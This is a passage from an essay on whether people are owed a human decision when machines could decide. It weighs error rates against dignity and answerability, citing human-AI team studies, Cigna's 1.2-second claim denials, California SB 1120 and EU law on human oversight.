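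An absolute ban on machine decisions requires an argument that no gain could ever justify them. The constitutive claim may not provide one, because even if a machine's sentence were not punishment, an emergency might justify it on other grounds. Tasioulas and Susienka both accept that other considerations can outweigh the values they defend, and dignity, answerability and role duties don't seem to support an absolute ban either.

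A legislature can still have good reason to write a rule without exceptions, even though the moral reason behind the rule is not absolute. If ministers could suspend the right to a human judge whenever the courts were overloaded, they might always claim that the courts were overloaded.

### Two hundred extra mistakes

The numbers in this example are invented. An office makes 10,000 decisions about childcare subsidies. A machine alone gets 4% of them wrong, and an officer working with the machine gets 6% wrong. Requiring the officer therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 600.

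Let *L* be the loss from one wrong decision and *v* the value to one applicant of having an officer decide. The requirement costs 200*L* and provides 10,000*v*, so it breaks even when *v* is one-fiftieth of *L*. If a wrong decision costs a family $3,000, having an officer decide must be worth at least $60 to each applicant.

More generally, *v* has to be at least *L* times the difference between the two error rates, plus each applicant's loss from waiting for an officer. The officer's pay, which the table leaves out, would raise this minimum.

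| Invented case | Loss from a wrong decision | Extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions | Cost of the wait, per person | Break-even value, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3,000 | 200 | $0 | $60 |
| Three-week wait | $3,000 | 200 | $50 | $110 |
| Smaller error gap | $3,000 | 50 | $0 | $15 |
| Higher stakes | $30,000 | 200 | $0 | $600 |
| Officer improves accuracy | $3,000 | 100 fewer | $0 | Below zero |

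Delay can matter almost as much as mistakes because it affects every applicant. If waiting costs each of 10,000 applicants $50, the total is $500,000, compared with $600,000 for the extra mistakes.

Higher stakes don't necessarily weaken the case for a human, since *v* may rise too. If a wrong sentence keeps a man in prison for an extra year, the break-even value is a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. Some defendants would give up a week of freedom to have a judge decide their case, but others wouldn't. Susienka thinks recognition matters most in grave decisions, but its value has to rise as fast as the harm a mistake would do.

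The calculation also changes if only some applicants have a claim to a decision by an officer. Suppose the office refuses 2,000 people and only they have that claim. If the officer still decides all 10,000 cases, her involvement must be worth $300 to each person refused to be justified. It would be better to let applicants ask for her. If 500 did, and their cases were typical, there would be ten extra mistakes instead of 200, all among people who had asked for her.

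All this assumes that someone can count the mistakes, which is easy with an income limit but not with a prison sentence. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. If a court tests only how well a sentencing program predicts reoffending, the program may have a low error rate because the test leaves out the other purposes of a sentence.

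The calculation also assumes that the claim is one consideration to be weighed against others. Someone who considers it a constraint would keep the officer even if the calculation came out somewhat against keeping her.

### Whether adding a human makes decisions worse

Researchers have often found a real gap in the same direction as the invented one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This second gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

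The effect of adding a human depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but people who saw the AI's predictions reached only 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, adding a human is most likely to cause mistakes where the AI is already better, and defenders of the process-based claim must then justify the human's involvement on grounds other than accuracy.

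Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read studies of generative AI, and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The AI was not always the better one, so this figure doesn't directly measure how much worse a machine does when a human is added. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although that is only a correlation.

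Asking people for help only when the AI is unsure may not gain much either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions ranging from reading long documents to detecting deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. However, the participants were not specialists, and trained officials might have helped more. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might have needed less help.

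The size of the gap also depends on how the human takes part. Most systems show the AI's advice to a person, who then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a method in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest, the second method was right about 4.5 percentage points more often. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they accepted it 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tiebreaker was worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right more often than not.

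This method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it doesn't always beat the AI alone. But it has another advantage for anyone who values answerability, because at least one person has always reached the final decision without seeing the AI's answer and so should be able to defend it.

Larger groups may do better still. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups combining humans and AI systems diagnosed more accurately than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. So the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors who used it doesn't show that including a human always reduces accuracy.

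An office can't measure the gap once and assume it will stay the same. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge's readiness to follow a program may depend on how often she sees its advice, how many high-risk warnings she handles and how many of its mistakes she notices. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who saw them in every case might rely on them more and make a different number of mistakes.

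Officials may also get better at working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* found no significant benefit from explanations. But a reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that people work better with AI when they get both explanations and feedback on whether their decisions were right. A welfare officer who never hears what happened to the people she refused has little chance to learn this way.

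### Who pays for the human

Nobody has measured *v* directly, but in one experiment people had to weigh process against accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) gave 1,919 American job seekers eight choices between hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal, among other things. Having a human decide made people about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had nearly the same effect.

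Taken literally, this would make a human worth about twenty percentage points of error, ten times the gap in the childcare example. But Wang and colleagues caution that the effects are not exchange rates. The choices were also hypothetical, and the human cost the applicants no time. The results on appeals are better evidence that people care about process. If job seekers wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in systems that made more mistakes, but they didn't. (They may, however, have doubted that appeals would work in such systems.)

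An adult patient who keeps her doctor despite a slightly higher risk of a wrong diagnosis bears most of that risk herself. But requiring a human decision can also delay decisions for people who never agreed to wait. Suppose officers can decide only 8,000 of the 10,000 childcare applications that arrive each month, whereas a machine could decide all of them. After a year, 24,000 people are waiting, with neither an accurate decision nor the human one that the requirement was meant to guarantee.

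Cost also matters because the money could be spent on something else. If an officer costs $25 per decision, the office spends $250,000 on 10,000 decisions, enough to pay for 83 subsidies of $3,000. A government can raise the money through taxes instead, but then taxpayers pay for it.

The criminal courts of England and Wales have a large backlog. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) shows that on 30 June 2026 there were 80,829 open cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019. Almost a third had been open for a year or more, according to the ministry's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). Its *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that the median age of an open case rose by 14% over 2025.

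To shorten the queue of cases, the government planned to have judges try more of them without a jury. On 4 October 2026 it said it would drop most of this plan because of the "strength of feeling" against it, although judges alone would still hear some long fraud cases. Nobody had proposed using a machine, but the example is relevant because many people value juries for more than their accuracy, and if juries slow the courts down, victims and defendants wait longer.

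It is not clear that defendants must give up juries for the backlog to fall. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) pointed out that the backlog fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2023, without any cut in jury trials. It had risen again by the end of June. But in the three months to June, a quarter of Crown Court trials were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead as planned and needed a new date, compared with 16% in 2019. The government should try to reduce that waste before it asks defendants to give up a jury. It plans to use AI to help schedule cases, which could shorten the wait without taking any decision away from a jury or judge.

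Sometimes one person's choice of process makes others wait. The government also wants courts, not defendants, to have the final say on where a case is heard, so that people accused of fairly minor crimes can't insist on a jury. Whatever one thinks of that proposal, a defendant who asks for a jury trial, which is slower, uses court time that other people need.

Charging people for a human would make them pay for their own choice, but only some could afford it. Levesque (2024) calls the human service that elites receive "analog privilege", and contrasts "premium human representation" for well-off legal clients with "economy-class approximations". If the office owes an officer to everyone it refuses, it can't provide one only to those who can pay.

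Even a free right of appeal can favor some people over others. An essay in Psyche, an online magazine, describes a hypothetical case in which the people who appeal against a machine's grades are mostly wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If human reviewers give in to them, the grades become less accurate overall. Students with correct marks and less persistent parents may then lose university places. An office that offers appeals should therefore check whether its reviewers' changes make its decisions more accurate.

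### Whether dignity has a price

Someone who thinks that dignity requires a human decision may reject the whole calculation. Kant held that what has dignity, unlike what has a price, cannot be replaced by something of equal value. On this view, asking whether an officer is worth $60 to an applicant wrongly puts a price on her dignity.

But people who get wrong decisions have dignity too. If the office knows that requiring an officer will produce 200 more mistakes, it has to justify the requirement to the people it fails.

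A defender could rightly say that a mistake isn't an insult. A court that convicts an innocent man after a careful trial harms him, but it takes him more seriously than a court that convicts him without a trial. This explains why greater accuracy doesn't excuse every shortcut. The argument is less persuasive if the court knew of a more accurate procedure and turned it down. The court would then have to tell him that it accepted a greater risk of jailing him wrongly because it preferred the procedure it used.

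The defender might also deny that the 200 mistakes can be added together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that wrongs to different people can't be summed, because nobody suffers the total. But by the same reasoning we couldn't sum harms either, and five deaths would be no worse than one.

Refusing to add up different people's complaints also does little to support keeping the officer. We would then have to compare complaints one at a time, and a mother who wrongly loses her subsidy has a bigger complaint than one who rightly loses it without an officer's attention. Anyone defending the officer needs to add, because the small complaints of 10,000 people can outweigh the large complaints of 200 only if they add up. The comparison is closer when the process matters more and the mistakes are smaller. A man who is correctly sentenced to five years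 in prison by a machine, with nobody willing to defend the decision, may have as serious a complaint as one whose judge mistakenly gives him an extra month.

Before the office decides any cases, nobody knows who will get the 200 extra wrong decisions. Each applicant can only ask whether having an officer is worth a two-point higher risk of a mistake. Saying yes doesn't mean she treats her dignity as something to be traded, just as choosing a riskier operation doesn't mean a patient treats her life that way. But if she would rather have the machine, the office can't easily use her own dignity to justify making her take the extra risk. A criminal court could point to what it owes the victim and the public, but a childcare office would have trouble finding a similar reason.

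## Decide what the human must actually do

An officer who studies the childcare applicant's file might be worth $60 to her, but one who only presses "approve" gives her nothing in return for the wait. A requirement for a human should therefore specify what the human must do, which depends on why the office owes her a human.

### A task for each source

If the requirement rests on recognition respect as Susienka understands it, someone has to know what the refusal will mean for the applicant's life, and an officer can't learn this from an income figure. He would need to know, for example, that she will have to give up her job without the subsidy, even though the rule doesn't take her job into account. The office would have to ask for more information than it needs to apply the rule, and some applicants would find that more intrusive than a decision by a machine. This is another reason to demand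 recognition only in grave decisions.

Answerability requires less knowledge of her life but more power. The officer must be able to reverse the refusal, understand it well enough to defend it, and give reasons in his own name. He doesn't have to retrace how the machine reached it. If the machine's reasoning isn't available, he can judge from the file whether the refusal is right and defend it on the grounds he finds there, provided he would have reversed it had those grounds failed. If he can't make sense of the case without the machine, he can't answer for the decision.

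To condemn a robber, a judge has to hold public office and explain in open court why this robbery deserves seven years. She may take the figure from a program, but unlike Judge Joe, she must decide for herself that it fits the crime. An analyst might check the figure more carefully, but wouldn't be condemning the robber, because the analyst doesn't hold that office or give reasons in court.

A teacher who assigns an essay must read it herself. An approval step would be useless because there is no decision to approve. The school's main job is to give her enough time to read.

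One person can't always do several of these jobs well. To catch a machine's mistakes, an officer should ideally judge the case before seeing the machine's answer, but to explain a refusal he may have to study that answer closely. Baum and Laux describe a similar conflict, in which someone who must act before a process can continue gets to know it well but may lose the distance needed to oversee it. They suggest having an independent person review patterns across many decisions. A welfare office could have an officer answer for each refusal that an applicant questions, and an auditor look for mistakes in all of them.

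### Review, opting out and exclusion

The three forms of a legal right to a human decision each suit some of these tasks better than others.

| Legal form | Source it serves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a human on request | Answerability, where the office can undo the decision | Many people never ask |
| Opting out in advance | Recognition respect, and other claims that a person can waive | People must know about the machine and have a decent alternative |
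| Barring machines from a decision | Public condemnation, and answerability where force is involved | A nominal human may be enough to comply |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform may remove a post automatically, but it must involve qualified staff in the review if the user complains. But a right to contest a decision doesn't always include a right to a human. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, obtain human intervention and express their views. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that if these are separate rights, someone who only contests a decision could get a new one made without any human involvement. The childcare applicant, for example, might appeal against one program's refusal and receive the same refusal from another program.

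Review also comes too late for anyone who should have had a person's attention before the decision. Letting people opt out of automated decisions solves that problem for those who can wait, but it can't work for public condemnation, because the defendant has no right to waive that.

A law that bars machines must specify whether it forbids all use of them or only decisions they make alone. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is often unclear, and that hybrid decisions will blur it further. Judge Joe would comply with a law that only required a human to pass sentence. Huq complained in 2020 that no jurisdiction had specified precisely what a right to a human decision involves.

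These rights do little for a student who wants her own teacher to read her essay, because none of them specifies which human must be involved.

### Why people follow the machine

People who review a machine's output tend to accept it because a machine produced it, which is called automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

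Officials may also follow a machine to protect themselves. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but if he overrides one that turns out to be right, he has to explain why. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently did what the program recommended. The briefing calls such arrangements "quasi-automation". It advises organizations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

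Researchers usually study automation bias because it leads to wrong decisions, but it also matters when the machine is right. If an officer accepts a correct refusal only because the machine produced it, he has no reasons of his own to give the applicant. If he checks each file and agrees with the machine every time, he isn't biased, and he can answer for every refusal.

### Blame without control

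An officer who can't control a system may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

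Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Blaming the operators drew attention away from the designers and managers.

A person in a moral crumple zone has too little control over the decision to answer for it, although having a named person to blame can look like accountability. If an office can't give its officers enough information and power to answer for refusals, it shouldn't put their names on the letters. The manager who chose the software should answer for it instead, though applicants would still have no one to defend the decision in their own case.

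### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At the American health insurer Cigna, a system called PxDx compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna didn't consider acceptable. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

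At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take doctors 100 hours in total. Cigna says the figure is inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit. But ProPublica also found an internal scorecard that supports much the same conclusion. It showed one doctor denying 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecard counted denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about its numbers.

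Cigna says PxDx was meant to speed up payment, and that its doctors could rely on published coverage policies while reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code and other basic information. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The reviews took place after treatment, so patients lost money but still received care.

At least one denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna denied the claim as medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

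Even if every denial had been correct under Cigna's policies, as the executive who developed the system more or less claimed, a patient could still complain that Cigna had sent her a medical judgment signed by a doctor who hadn't made one. A doctor should have opened the file unless a list of codes can settle whether Cigna should pay. If it can, Cigna should honestly say so in its letter and offer a doctor's review to anyone who asks, though many states would have to change their laws to allow this.

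A right to appeal didn't solve the problem, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 15,000 out of 300,000 people would appeal, and no doctor would open the files of the other 285,000.

ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents and that two bodies that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

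The judge dismissed the patients' claim that Cigna owed them the benefits, because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. But the judge let some of them pursue the claim that a doctor should have made the decision. So a complaint about process can succeed, at least at this stage, where a complaint about the result has failed. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

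### What California now requires

California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer. It bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent, licensed professional may decide that care isn't necessary, and that person must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The full text is in *California SB 1120* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

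The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) explains that state law had already reserved such denials for clinicians. The new law also describes what the clinician has to do. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds is still a clinician, but can hardly have considered each patient's medical history.

The bill's author gave mainly outcome-based reasons, warning that wrongful denials can lead to serious illness and death. The committee's analysis discusses a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, so the law was not simply a response to Cigna. Still, its requirements fit answerability well. Software may approve care but not refuse it. The insurer must explain a refusal clearly to the patient and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The law would fit answerability even better if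 the patient got the number too.

The law sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer could still require its doctors to review files very quickly. Insurers' associations had opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval.

### What European law asks

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. Among other exceptions, national law may permit them, but safeguards such as human intervention must then apply. Baum and Laux point out that, as the article is worded, a decision might fall outside it even if the human involved approves everything without thinking. But in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank therefore can't count on avoiding Article 22 by having a clerk sign off on decisions that simply follow the score.

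Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more of the human. People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes interpreting what a system does, intervening and stopping it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that this presumes "almost superhuman capacities".

These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). For stand-alone systems used in areas such as education, credit and law enforcement, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2028. The Act covers only AI, so a program that just compares an income with a limit would probably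 fall outside it.

Article 22 gives process limited protection. Where it applies, someone can invoke it even after a correct decision, but it specifies little about what the human must then do. Article 14 is more detailed about the human's role, but its aim is mainly better results, since the overseer is there to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That reason for having an overseer weakens as systems become safer. A defender could reply that dignity is one of those fundamental rights, but would then have to show that a correct decision by a machine violates it.

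The EDPS briefing also focuses mostly on results, defining "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. By that definition, an officer who carefully reviews two thousand refusals and finds them all correct has provided no meaningful oversight, although he could defend each one to the person refused. Schwemer and Koivisto ask whether error rates are the right benchmark or whether human involvement is "about something else entirely". If it is about answerability, a better law would apply even to correct decisions, as Article 22 can, and describe the human's task, as SB 1120 does.

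### Signs that nobody is deciding

An office can check fairly cheaply whether its requirement is being met. There are four things to look for:

- The human has time to read whatever the decision depends on.
- She departs from the machine's output when it is wrong.
- She can refuse to approve it without asking permission or suffering for it.
- The person affected gets reasons, and can reach someone who will defend or change the decision.

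Time per case is the easiest to measure. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare an income with a limit, but nobody can consider a prison sentence that quickly. Measuring time can show that the human can't have done the job, but not that she did it. If the office locked the "approve" button for two minutes, some officers would wait out the two minutes without reviewing the case.

The rate of departure is harder to interpret. If a machine gets 4% of its refusals wrong, an officer who has approved a thousand in a row has probably let about forty mistakes through. If the machine is almost never wrong, a careful officer and a careless one will both approve nearly everything. The office could then plant a few wrong recommendations, without letting any take effect, and see whether the officer notices. It could also give her the file without the machine's summary and ask her to explain the refusal.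 The second test is better if her role is to answer for decisions, because she may be good at spotting mistakes but unable to justify a decision.

An official may have authority on paper but not in practice. In 2020, Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize English exam grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Cigna's doctors had the power to decide, but ProPublica reported that the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. An office creates similar pressure if it makes officers write a justification only when they disagree with the machine.

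Answerability depends most on the reasons given to the person, which an office can easily overlook because it is watching its own staff. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that writing on human oversight usually concentrates on the operator and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. An office can test its reasons by checking how it replies when an applicant raises a point that the first letter didn't mention. If she writes that last month's income included back pay and receives the same paragraph, probably nobody has read her letter.

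These checks work less well for a teacher's reading or a doctor's company. A school could time how long a teacher spends on each essay, but she might resent it and pay more attention to the time than to the essay. The student can better judge whether her essay was read. If it argued that the town should close its zoo and the teacher's only comment is "good structure", the student has reason to wonder whether anyone read it.
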